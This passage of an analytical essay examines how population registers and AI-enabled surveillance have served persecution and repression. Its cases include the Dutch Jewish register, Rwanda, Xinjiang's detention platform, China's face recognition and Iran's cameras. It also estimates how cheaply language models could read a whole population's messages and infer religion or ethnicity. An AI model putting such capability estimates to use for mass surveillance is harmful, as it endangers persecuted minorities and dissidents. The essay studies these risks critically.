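They explain the national difference mainly by how the Germans ran the deportations. In the Netherlands the German police had almost complete control, and after a general strike in February 1941 they avoided open violence where they could. They gave tens of thousands of Jews provisional exemptions from deportation and later withdrew them one by one. In Belgium the police carried out violent mass arrests from the beginning, which frightened the remaining Jews into hiding. Belgians also began organizing help sooner. Dutch networks for people in hiding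 developed only after the strikes of April and May 1943, when the Germans had already taken most of the Jews away.

In their comparison, French police arrested two out of three of the Jews deported from France, a far larger share than the Dutch police (one in four) or the Belgian police (one in six). But the Germans relied so heavily on the French government that it could slow the deportations by refusing to help. From October 1942, under pressure from the churches and the United States, it stopped making large-scale arrests.

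These explanations are more compatible than the historians' disagreements suggest. Officials who granted and withdrew tens of thousands of exemptions needed to know who everyone was, so the register probably made the German policy of deception practical. It let a fairly small number of officials summon people by name and take them a few at a time, without the mass raids that would have sent everyone else into hiding. Comparing the three countries can't show how many deaths this caused, because they also differed in their occupiers, their police and the origins of their Jewish populations.

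### Denmark

Danish towns kept population registers too, yet nearly all of Denmark's Jews survived. Over 7,000 of them, or 95 percent, escaped to Sweden in October 1943 (Humanity in Action, *Copenhagen*, 2013). The Germans deported 470 (United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, *Denmark*).

The Danish government stayed in office after the invasion and never made Jews identify themselves or wear a star, so Denmark had no equivalent of the 1941 Dutch registration or the "J" on Dutch identity cards. Denmark is therefore a poor test of whether a register like the Dutch one is harmless. It is better evidence that the danger depends on what a register contains and whether a government agrees to add to it.

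The Germans did get some names. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Gestapo arrests Danish professors for protesting against deportations of Jews*, a wartime report, describes armed agents raiding the Jewish community's offices in September 1943 and taking its membership lists. Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Flight and Rescue of the Jews of Denmark* notes that the lists were incomplete because the Nazis counted as Jews many people who did not belong to the community. But the Germans' main problem was that word of the operation got out before it began. When the police arrived at the addresses they had, most people had gone.

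Having neutral Sweden a short boat ride away helped the Danish Jews a great deal. The Netherlands bordered only Germany, occupied Belgium and the sea, so a Dutch family who heard a similar warning in July 1942 would have had far fewer places to go. The Danish Jews were also few, and by the time the Germans came for them the war was going badly for Germany, which made Danes more willing to take risks and some Germans less eager to pursue them.

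### Japanese Americans and Rwanda

The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry during the Second World War. The Census Bureau published its first special figures on them two days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, using a question about race in the 1940 census. It then gave the army counts for small districts and maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block. It also sent Calvert Dedrick, one of its senior experts, to San Francisco to help. Before Congress changed the law that kept individuals' answers confidential, the bureau's director was already willing to let the military check them.

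In 2001 Seltzer and Anderson had no definitive evidence that the Census Bureau had handed over names, but they later found such evidence in archives. In August 1943, after a wartime law had lifted the confidentiality rules, the bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

By then most of the internees had been in camps for a year. The army had emptied whole districts of the West Coast by posting notices that ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to report, so it had little need for a list of individuals, and block counts were enough to plan the buses and guards. The same census covered Hawaii, where people of Japanese ancestry made up more than a third of the population, but the authorities interned fewer than two thousand of them because Hawaii's economy depended on the rest. This supports Harari's point that people whose work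 a government needs have some protection, and it shows again that the same records can lead to very different results.

In Rwanda, the population register helped create the groups it described. During the 1930s the Belgian colonial government used it to sort everyone into Hutu and Tutsi, which had been much looser categories. At first this was to favour the Tutsi, but the Belgians switched their support to the Hutu in 1959. Independent Rwanda kept both the register and the identity cards showing each person's ethnicity. By 1994 every local government office was sending monthly population figures by ethnicity to the capital, along with lists of who had moved in or out. Seltzer and Anderson write that the organizers of that year's genocide used this information to plan the killing and help carry it out, though nobody had yet worked out its role in detail.

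Identity cards mattered most at roadblocks, where militiamen stopped travellers they did not know and killed those whose cards were marked "Tutsi". In the countryside, where most Rwandans lived, neighbours already knew who was Tutsi. A card marked "Hutu" did not always save someone the killers thought looked Tutsi. The Rwandan state was poor and kept its register on paper, but it could find its victims because so many people were willing to point them out or kill them.

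Records are most useful to a persecutor who cannot count on local people for help. German police in Amsterdam were strangers in a city where many residents had gone on strike over the treatment of the Jews, so they gained far more from a good list than a Rwandan militiaman did in his own village. A state that can identify people from its own files has less need to win over their neighbours, but it still needs a reason to persecute them and police willing to arrest them.

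### What people gain from being on record

Being unknown to the state has its own dangers. A girl without a birth certificate may be unable to prove she is too young to marry, and people without papers may be unable to prove their citizenship. In 2010 the British Home Office destroyed the landing cards of people who had come from the Caribbean decades earlier. The cards were among the few official records of when they had arrived. The government later demanded that long-term residents prove their right to stay, and many members of this "Windrush generation" could not. Some lost their jobs, homes or medical care, and the government wrongly detained or deported others.

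Seltzer and Anderson acknowledge that population data also have good uses. Democracies use them to divide up seats in parliament, and health services use them to control epidemics. Treaties between the United States and Native American nations provided for censuses partly to share out land and payments fairly, though the government also used censuses to organize the expulsion of tribes from the East. Prosecutors used population statistics in the trials of Nazi war criminals, and truth commissions have used them to document state killings. A persecutor's own lists can help convict him, since they are evidence that the killing was organized and not a sudden outburst of popular hatred.

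Most of these benefits do not require the state to know which individuals belong to which group. A register can prove a person's age and citizenship without recording her religion, and the Dutch removed religion from theirs soon after the war. Seltzer and Anderson call not collecting such data the ultimate safeguard, because nobody can misuse data that doesn't exist. France went further in 1978 with a law against the computer storage of data on people's racial origins, opinions or union membership.

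The hardest objection comes from advocates for some vulnerable groups. Seltzer and Anderson report that in the United States and Britain, such advocates have been among the strongest supporters of detailed ethnic statistics, because discrimination is hard to prove without them. A sample survey that asks a few thousand people about their ethnicity and income can reveal discrimination without producing a list of everyone in the group. Because it covers so few people, the survey gives worse information about small towns and small minorities, but it is also of little use to someone planning arrests.

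### Old data and unrecorded traits

The people who decide what to record rarely control who will use it. Methorst described his register as a help to social research, and within three years Lentz was using it to register Jews. Rwanda's register passed from a colonial government that favoured the Tutsi to the organizers of a genocide against them. In Sri Lanka in 1983, rioters apparently found Tamil homes and businesses with the help of official voting and tax records not designed for that purpose. A citizen who trusts the present government with her data also has to trust every later government and anyone who steals a copy. The merging of federal databases in the United States has raised this question of trust again.

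Old data is hard to delete completely. In 1946 the Dutch government destroyed the registration forms and told towns to send in every card marked with a "J". But many towns had kept copies of the lists they made for the Germans, and Croes and Tammes used those copies for their research sixty years later. Digital files are much easier to copy than paper ones.

AI weakens the ultimate safeguard, which is not recording a trait at all, because it can often infer the trait from other data. People have always guessed religion or ethnicity from surnames, accents and faces, but only one person at a time. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the Facebook "likes" of some 58,000 volunteers. Given one Christian and one Muslim, the model correctly distinguished them 82 percent of the time.

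That model had to learn from people whose religion the researchers already knew. A large language model can guess without any such examples. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested GPT-4, a much weaker model than today's, on the comments of 520 Reddit users, asking it for eight personal attributes, including age, income and place of birth. Its first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. The researchers judged the answers against the conclusions of human readers, so the test shows that GPT-4 could match careful people at roughly a hundredth of the cost, but not what it could infer about users who reveal little.

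An inferred list is still worse than a recorded one. Jews made up about 1.5 percent of the Dutch population before the war. Suppose a model classified a million people, including a group of that size, and was right about 95 percent of members and 95 percent of everyone else. It would find 14,250 of the 15,000 members but also flag 49,250 other people. Fewer than a quarter of the people on its list would belong to the group, and it would make far more mistakes than the 1941 registration did.

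But this is much easier than finding ten dissidents in a million. The group is far larger, and membership is usually a settled fact that officials can check by looking at a grandparent's birth certificate or questioning the neighbours. The model would have narrowed a million people to about 63,500, whom the police could examine more closely. A government that punishes people for outward signs of religion, as China has in Xinjiang, might not bother with these checks.

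Inference also undermines the sample survey as a safeguard. A survey that links a few thousand people's ethnicity to their other records provides the data an engineer needs to train a model like Kosinski's, which could then estimate the ethnicity of everyone who was never asked. Refusing to answer would no longer protect people whose shopping, friends and travel resembled those of people who had answered.

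## Whether AI surveillance has suppressed opposition

Governments now combine their registers with cameras, phone records and face recognition, so they can track what people do as well as where they live. It is hard to measure whether this has reduced opposition, because police buy the most surveillance where they expect the most trouble. A simple comparison of cities could therefore make cameras appear to cause protests.

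### Face recognition in China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) got around this problem in *AI-tocracy*, an economics paper that shares its title with Cao, Li and Yue's study of censorship. They compared China's prefectures, most of which consist of a city and the countryside around it. They measured unrest by counting 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In about 28,000 of these, police and other security agencies bought from companies that make face recognition software. One contract, with a city police department in Heilongjiang Province, required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

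Police bought more of this technology after unrest, along with more high-resolution cameras. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, purchases of the technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

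To test whether face recognition reduced unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, a cause of unrest that the police could not influence. When people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder or heavy rain affect whether people in other places protest that day too. The researchers used 18 weather measurements to predict unrest in each prefecture, then checked whether weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of face recognition than elsewhere.

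Each additional standard deviation of past police purchases of AI reduced the effect of favourable weather on unrest by about a quarter. For example, weather that would otherwise have brought eight extra incidents would bring six. Where police had accumulated both face recognition and cameras, the reduction was about half, but cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no detectable difference, which makes it less likely that the quieter prefectures were quieter simply because they were richer or better run.

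In MIT News' *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Martin Beraja concludes that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". The evidence supports this, but not conclusively. Although the weather was random, prefectures did not buy the technology at random, so heavily equipped ones may have differed in other ways, such as having more informers. The researchers tested several alternative explanations, including past unrest, police hiring and local leaders' hopes of promotion, and none explained the result. Weather alone did not strongly predict unrest, so the method depends on combining it with unrest elsewhere on the same day. The main estimate is also imprecise, and in its basic form it only just passes a lenient statistical test.

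The measure of unrest has problems too. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests; the rest were demands and threats, such as a call for an official to resign. GDELT also counts only what the news reports, so a government that kept protests out of the news would appear to have prevented them. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors usually tolerate reports of local unrest, and that they got similar results for all three kinds of incident, which censors probably treat differently. Their data end in 2020 and cover only face recognition, so they leave out the nationwide protests of 2022 and the language models that can now read what people write. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable.

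In the other half of the study, which is about the companies, firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers, and the firms became about three times as likely to start exporting. One likely reason is that police contracts give companies access to huge amounts of video, which they can use to train other products. Face recognition also avoids the data problem that Eddie Yang found in censorship, since people's faces stay the same even when fear leads them to hide their opinions.

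*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses a much larger set of 136,330 protests and locates surveillance cameras by applying computer vision to 8.2 million street-view images of China. Cities that had bought face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone did not reliably predict how many protests a city had. Protests were less common within about 200 metres of the most heavily monitored places, with some sign that people had moved a few streets away. The paper infers that cameras mostly change where people protest, while face recognition helps police find organizers before a protest grows. These are correlations, and cities with face recognition may also have had more effective police. But two studies with different data both found that cameras do little by themselves, which suggests that the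 software matters.

Nobody has yet published similar measurements for newer systems. AsiaNews' *Beijing is testing algorithms to 'prevent' social unrest* describes Chinese projects that would combine data from cameras, satellites and social media with reports from social services to warn officials of unrest in advance.

### Arresting some people and spending less on the rest

A place can have little protest because the police have arrested the organizers or because the government has given people what they wanted. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance leads rulers to make more arrests and fewer concessions. A ruler wants to keep committed opponents from joining forces with people who are only mildly unhappy. If the ruler cannot tell them apart, the best option is to spend money on things everyone can use, such as schools and clinics, which satisfy the moderates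 and isolate the radicals. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, arresting them is cheaper than paying for those services.

Xu tested this on the Golden Shield, a Chinese police network that linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner bought a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. About 40 prefectures had finished the first phase by 2005, and some 280 finished later. Afterwards, security spending in counties in the early prefectures rose by 4 to 12 percent more than in other counties, depending on the statistical method. Their spending on welfare and farming grew less than elsewhere.

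In the second phase, police installed street cameras in 660 pilot counties and city districts. The number of political prisoners there nearly doubled compared with other counties. But the starting number was only 0.13 known prisoners per county each year, so the increase was about one extra prisoner a year for every ten counties. The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide.

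The spending figures cover only two years after the first phase. The police ministry had also praised the prefectures in the early group for excellent work, so their police may have been unusually ambitious. But security spending in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2005, which makes this explanation less likely. A larger problem is that a rise in arrests does not show that the police arrested the right people or prevented any protests.

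Xu's results also suggest that people who have never opposed the government may end up with fewer hospital beds, because surveillance leaves it with less need to win them over. A count of protests would not show this harm. Harari expected rulers to neglect people whose work they no longer needed, but surveillance may give rulers a reason to neglect people who are still working.

### How Xinjiang's police chose whom to detain

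China has used surveillance most intensively in Xinjiang, mainly against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flags people for officials to investigate. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app officials used to access the platform and worked out how it functioned.

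Officials had to enter details ranging from people's exact height to the colour of their car. The platform's alerts led them to investigate people who used an unusual amount of electricity, carried a phone registered to someone else or left their home area without permission. The app listed 36 types of people as deserving attention, including those who seldom used their front door. At least some alerts came from simple rules, such as a rule to investigate anyone driving a car registered to another person. So although Xinjiang's checkpoints do use face recognition, much of the platform's work may have required little AI.

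The app gave officials a chance to correct mistakes. Someone visited for using too much electricity could explain that he had bought a new appliance, and the official could record that. A second check like this can, in theory, remove most false alarms, but this one removed few. According to a confidential bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in November 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and placed another 706 in criminal detention, so about two thirds of those flagged were detained.

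Nearly all of these detentions must have been mistakes if their purpose was to find people planning violence, but the government was not trying to avoid such mistakes. Internal documents that the *New York Times* published the same month include an order to officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". Human Rights Watch later studied a list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, in the west of the region. The platform had flagged one of them, whom Human Rights Watch called Ms. T, for links to "sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number, which her sister answered when researchers rang it.

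Xinjiang shows how a government can escape the calibration dilemma if it regards a whole minority as suspect and is willing to punish innocent people. The authorities there set a very low threshold for suspicion, and the expected backlash did not come, at least not openly. The Chinese government says there have been no terrorist attacks in the region since the end of 2016. But Xinjiang also had checkpoints, camps and a huge police force, so the calm can't be attributed to the software alone.

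Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compare the platform with five systems from other countries, including American number plate readers and British police vans with face recognition. They found that many of the features that make abuse easier appear in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these to differ. Examples include police access to administrative records and human reviewers who do not really check the computer's output. They chose six systems with enough public information to study, so they cannot say how common these features are. The consequences, however, differ a great deal. Someone whom a British police van wrongly identifies may have an unpleasant few minutes and can complain afterwards, but Ms. T had no such remedy.

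### Health codes and blank paper

During the pandemic, China gave nearly everyone in the country a risk rating. From February 2020, cities introduced health codes, which people displayed on their phones, usually in apps run by Alibaba or Tencent. People with a green code could enter shops and stations, while those with a yellow or red code could have to stay home or go into quarantine. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that some people got a red code without a clear explanation or any workable way to appeal.

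In April 2022, several rural banks in the province of Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their money. When depositors planned to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, that June, many found that their Covid health codes had turned red. The city's own investigators later reported that officials had turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red. Of these, 871 were outside Zhengzhou and had scanned a copy of one of the city's location codes that someone had sent them. The authorities punished five officials.

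The red codes delayed the depositors for only a few weeks. On 10 July about a thousand of them gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat them. The next day, financial regulators announced that they would start repaying the smaller deposits. Turning the codes red didn't require AI, because somebody only had to change database entries. People across China learned from the episode that officials could use a health measure to stop a protest.

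That October, a man named Peng Lifa hung banners from Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling for an end to lockdowns and to Xi Jinping's rule. Censors deleted pictures of the banners. The Record's *China’s tech weapons roll in to quell demonstrations, identify protesters* reports that they also limited searches for the word "Beijing". On 24 November, a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed lockdown barriers had kept the victims from escaping. Over the next few days, crowds gathered in Beijing, Shanghai, Wuhan and other cities. Many protesters held blank sheets of paper, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to resign.

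Surveillance did not prevent the White Paper protests, but it helped the police find participants afterwards. The *New York Times* interviewed a protester in Beijing who had worn a balaclava and goggles and changed his jacket on the way. The police phoned him the next day because his phone had been near the protest. Twenty minutes later three officers were at his door, though he had not told them where he lived. Robert Potter, a security analyst, told *The Record* that the Chinese government does not "give movements a chance to dig in". The protests ended within days and produced no lasting organization.

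The protesters nevertheless got much of what they had asked for when the government dropped most of its Covid restrictions on 7 December. It is unclear how much difference the protests made, since lockdowns were also hurting the economy and could no longer contain the latest variant.

Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* offers a theory that may help explain why people protested despite heavy surveillance. In this theory, surveillance can frighten citizens, who expect a better-informed government to be more repressive, but it can also give them an opportunity to coordinate when they have access to public information. Health codes may have had both effects. Unlike a secret police file, which gives one person a private reason to be angry, the codes and lockdowns gave hundreds of millions of people the same complaint, and each could see that the others shared it.

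### Iran's cameras and the January 2026 uprising

Iran's government has used surveillance to enforce a headscarf rule that women were already breaking in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Amini, 22, died after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf. After months of protests, the police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to identify women with uncovered hair. By June, according to Amnesty International, they reported sending almost a million warning texts about women in cars, impounding 2,000 vehicles and referring over 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts. In 2025, United Nations investigators described drones used to look for women with uncovered hair, and an app, Nazer, that let approved members of the public report a car's number plate.

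More and more women in Iran went without headscarves despite the cameras. In December 2024 the government even put a harsher dress law on hold, apparently because it feared more unrest. Better information does little for a government that already knows about more disobedience than it can deal with. In Iran, the cameras could identify some of the women, but the authorities could not punish them all.

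In late December 2025, shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike over the collapse of Iran's currency, and by January people were protesting in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian call these the largest protests since the 1979 revolution. On 8 January 2026 the government shut down the internet, and that night and the next its forces killed thousands of people, many of them with live ammunition.

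Estimates of the number of deaths differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Source | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian government | 3,117 | Official count, including members of the security forces |
| HRANA, a rights group based in the United States | About 7,000 by February | Deaths confirmed one by one, with thousands more under review |
| *Time* magazine | Up to 30,000 on 8 and 9 January | Two officials in Iran's health ministry |
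| Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London | More than 36,500 | Documents it said it had obtained |

The government has reason to give a low number. HRANA's figure is probably a minimum because it excludes deaths the group could not confirm, and the internet shutdown made confirmation harder. The two highest figures depend on unnamed officials and documents that outsiders cannot easily check. Even the lowest figure would make this one of the deadliest crackdowns on protest anywhere in recent decades.

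Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that the regime survived through extreme violence, not through its control of technology. That is largely right, but the regime also used its control of technology when it cut off the internet, which made it harder for protesters to organize and for the world to see what was happening. The shutdown probably also deprived the police of much of their information about what people were planning.

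The evidence from Iran is consistent with the Chinese studies. The incidents in *AI-tocracy* were mostly local, and police who can identify a few organizers may be able to stop a dispute about wages or land from growing. Identifying organizers is much less useful once millions of people are in the streets. Better surveillance may therefore reduce the number of small protests without protecting a government from a rare, enormous one. It may even make enormous protests harder to predict, if small ones used to serve as a warning.

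### Selling surveillance abroad

Governments that cannot build these systems can buy them. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,636 international deals for face recognition and similar technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215.

Among the hundred largest economies, established democracies averaged 18 deals each to buy surveillance AI, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But established democracies are also richer and buy more of most things. After allowing for the size of each country's economy and its purchases of other advanced technology, Beraja and colleagues found that the less democratic countries were somewhat more likely to import surveillance AI, especially from China. Neither American exports of surveillance AI nor China's exports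 of other advanced technology showed a similar bias toward less democratic countries.

Less democratic governments also bought more surveillance AI from China in years when they faced more unrest, much as Chinese police did. At the same time, their elections tended to become less fair and less peaceful. In an article for interest.co.nz, the researchers decline to say that the AI made the elections worse. They think the purchases and the worse elections both came from a government's attempt to gain more control. For example, a president determined to win every election may harass the opposition and buy cameras in the same year.

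The evidence on cause and effect is better for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), studied 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. They used countries without such projects to estimate what would have happened in each recipient country otherwise. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all increased after the deals, by about 20 to 25 percent of the difference between an average autocracy and an average democracy. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that difference. In democracies they found no clear or consistent effect, which they attribute partly to courts, legislatures and independent media.

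Carter and Carter also found that, after accounting for other factors, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive Huawei projects. Poor and populous countries were more likely to receive them, as were countries that already received Chinese aid. This makes it harder to argue that repression rose only because Huawei's customers were the governments most intent on repression.

But most of these projects supplied ordinary telecommunications equipment, which may have had little to do with AI. The measures of repression are expert ratings, and experts who had heard about a Huawei contract might have rated the country more harshly. Some of the deals also seem too small to affect repression nationwide. One provided 20 cameras at ten places in Kampala, Uganda's capital. Ugandan security services were using Huawei technology by 2018 to track the opposition politician Bobi Wine, but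 they had harassed President Museveni's opponents long before that. Some small contracts may have been a sign of closer cooperation with China, which could have affected repression in other ways.

Researchers still disagree about how much China's surveillance exports matter. *Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that earlier work substantially overstates how far China exports digital repression. The South China Morning Post reported in 2026 on a survey of "smart city" surveillance in 11 African countries, all of which had bought from Chinese companies. The survey found that governments had often used systems sold for public safety against activists and political opponents, and attributed this to a lack of legal oversight.

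More than 100,000 documents leaked in September 2025 show that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, sold equipment for monitoring and blocking internet traffic to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. Geedge is linked to Fang Binxing, who helped design China's internet censorship system. Journalists and rights groups, including Amnesty International and the research group InterSecLab, analyzed the documents. The equipment can detect people who use virtual private networks (VPNs) to get around censorship, and block the tools they use. InterSecLab found that the system in Myanmar could monitor 81 million connections at once.

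All four governments had restricted the internet before they bought from Geedge. Pakistan had used equipment from Sandvine, a Canadian company, and Geedge took over after Sandvine left. The leak therefore suggests that Geedge let governments do more of what they were already doing, not that China turned free countries into repressive ones. It also suggests that a ban by one exporting country may only send the customer to another.

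Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021 and was shooting protesters within weeks, but it did not begin blocking VPNs on a large scale until mid-2024. By then armed opposition groups had taken large parts of the country, where the army could no longer make arrests.

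## Whether AI frees rulers from needing other people

Myanmar's army could monitor 81 million internet connections, but it had nobody to make arrests in the territory it had lost. Rulers have always needed other people to watch the population, use force against it and share the work of governing. Those people have their own interests, so they may shirk, demand a lot in return for their help or turn on the ruler. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The Amsterdam detective who sat on a bench instead of searching a suspected hideout is one example.

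In the interview with Truex, Roberts says that AI might ease this problem in surveillance, because a government could get its information from machines rather than from people with different incentives. If AI could also do the work of soldiers and advisers, a ruler might need hardly anyone. So far, though, AI has greatly reduced the work of reading what people write without making it much easier to arrest them.

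### What it costs to watch everyone

By 1988 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had 91,015 full-time employees and 189,000 informants, according to BStU, the German agency that looked after its files. The Stasi inspected mail, eavesdropped on people who criticized the regime and secretly broke into their apartments. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts East Germany's population at 16 million, so about one person in 57 worked for the Stasi. Stasi-Mediathek, an online archive of Stasi documents, describes the informants as the regime's most important instrument of repression. The Stasi occasionally ordered them to influence people as well as report on them.

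Language models can now do much of the reading and summarizing that this system required. Suppose a government wants to read everything that 100 million people write or say into a phone, and each person produces 5,000 tokens a day. Tokens are the pieces of words that models process, and 5,000 of them make about 3,750 words. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day can read 120,000 words, the daily output of 32 people, so the government would need about 3.1 million full-time human readers.

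A model would have to read 500 billion tokens a day. In 2025 Google charged $0.10 per million input tokens for its small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model. Anthropic charged $5 per million for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the end of that year. The table uses those prices and assumes a human reader earns $10,000 a year.

| Reader | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 million people | $86 million | $31 billion |
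| Claude Opus 4.5 | $2.5 million | $900 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $50,000 | $18 million |

Companies charge more for what a model writes than for what it reads. A 50-token note on each person would add $2,000 a day with the Google model, or $125,000 with the Anthropic one. Prices for a given level of ability have been falling quickly, so a government would probably pay less today.

These calculations leave out the cost of collecting the text and acting on it. If the model flagged 1 percent of the population each day and an investigator spent half an hour on each case, the government would need 62,500 investigators. That is about two thirds of the Stasi's full-time staff, though for a population six times as large. A second model could check the cases first, but only if the government trusted it to clear suspects. Pan says nobody knows yet whether AI will make sorting information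 cheaper overall, because people are using the same models to produce far more of it.

### Why China still uses so many people

China has surveillance technology that the Stasi never had, but it also relies on an enormous number of human watchers. In *The Sentinel State* (2023), Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, argues that the Chinese system is above all labour-intensive. He bases his account largely on yearbooks in which local governments and police bureaus report their achievements.

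Relative to its population, China has managed with far fewer secret police than East Germany, but apparently not with far fewer informants. In an interview with Kuo (2024), also titled *The Sentinel State*, Pei estimates that China's main domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. At the Stasi's ratio of full-time officers to population, it would have 8.4 million. But in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), Pei estimates that China has as many as 15 million active informants. That is about one person in 93, close to the Stasi's one in 85. The two groups of informants are not quite the same, since most of China's seem to report to local party organizations rather than to the police.

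Other people watch as part of their jobs. Universities, state-owned companies and neighbourhood committees all have surveillance duties, and many pay for their own security staff. The government has also divided communities into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols it and reports problems through a phone app. Covering the whole country would take about 1.4 million attendants. Pei told China Media Project that grid management relied much more on people than on technology, and worked well during the pandemic.

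In China Leadership Monitor, Pei argues that China's surveillance system would be better organized and more economical than those of earlier communist states even without its technology. Pei thinks the technology is fairly easy to defeat. A mask can confuse a camera and aluminium foil can block a phone's signal, but people don't know which colleague is an informant. Foreign governments that buy Chinese equipment should therefore not expect the same results, because they lack the party organization that goes with it.

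This is good evidence about how China built its system, but most of the building happened before language models could read and summarize text well. Judging by Pei's figures, models could take over a large part of the informants' work. Only about 3 percent of what ordinary informants report concerns enemies of the regime. The rest is about what is going on in society, and a government could learn much of that from people's messages. Among spies who worked directly for the police, according to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about half simply passed on what they heard, 40 percent watched places such as stations and libraries, and 10 percent infiltrated criminal gangs, dissident groups and underground churches. Cameras can watch a station, and an AI could pose as a member of an online group, but infiltrating an underground church that meets in somebody's kitchen still requires a person.

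Censorship still requires people too. Law notes that in the exported Chinese systems InterSecLab studied, AI flags users or traffic as suspicious. Human analysts then review the alerts, adjust the system's sensitivity and decide what to do next. These analysts may be few, but they make the decisions that most affect the person under suspicion.

If AI were saving China a great deal of labour, the savings might show in its security budget. The central government planned to spend 258.3 billion yuan on public security in 2026, up 5.9 percent, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown of Li Qiang's Work Report & 2026 Budgets Report*. Total central spending was to grow by 3.5 percent. Report's *China sharply increases military spending* converts the security figure to $37.4 billion, so having Claude Opus 4.5 read everything 100 million people write would have cost less than 3 percent of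 the security budget.

The true total is much larger. CSIS's *Making Sense of China's Government Budget* explains that nearly all official military spending is central, but local governments do most of the spending in other categories, including public security. Pei puts the local share of domestic security spending at 85 percent. If that still holds, China will spend roughly 1.7 trillion yuan on domestic security in 2026, not far below its official defence budget of 1.91 trillion. Law cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019 on "stability maintenance", the official term for preventing unrest. That was more than its official military budget that year.

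Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced these costs, and Pei believes that technology raises them because somebody has to maintain, upgrade and clean the cameras. That reasoning applies much less to software that reads text. A growing budget doesn't show that AI fails to save labour, because a government may buy more surveillance when each hour of it gets cheaper.

Even if AI does the reading, the number of officers might still limit surveillance. Pei estimates that just under 1 percent of the population is on the government's watch lists, and thinks 2 percent could overwhelm the system. AI could help track twice as many people, but officers would still have to visit them, warn them and sometimes stop them from leaving home.

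The system was also slow when the White Paper protests began. They broke out on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and those in Shanghai waited for instructions from a Politburo that did not meet that day. An AI could have responded within minutes, but only if the leaders had let it act without them. Leaders who keep such decisions for themselves may be reluctant to hand them to a machine.

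### Soldiers who refuse to shoot

In the passage that Truex quotes, Amodei writes that autocracies are limited by having to use humans, who "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". The Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu ran into those limits in December 1989. Svolik recounts in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* how a crowd of about 100,000 that the government had assembled in Bucharest began demanding Ceauşescu's resignation. He offered higher salaries, then ordered the security forces to disperse the crowd. As protests spread across the country, the army stopped using force against them. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest, and after a short military trial soldiers shot him and his wife.

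But many soldiers do obey. Seven months before Ceauşescu fell, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Army against the protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army went in without him and killed at least hundreds of people. Iran's forces killed thousands in two nights in January 2026. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, mention one possible reason why some forces obey and others refuse. Egypt and Tunisia had relatively professional armies, which resisted calls for a brutal crackdown during the Arab Spring. Syria's security services were largely clan-based, so their members stood to lose a great deal if the regime fell, and they fought for it. A ruler who chooses his soldiers carefully may already have most of what Amodei fears drones would provide.

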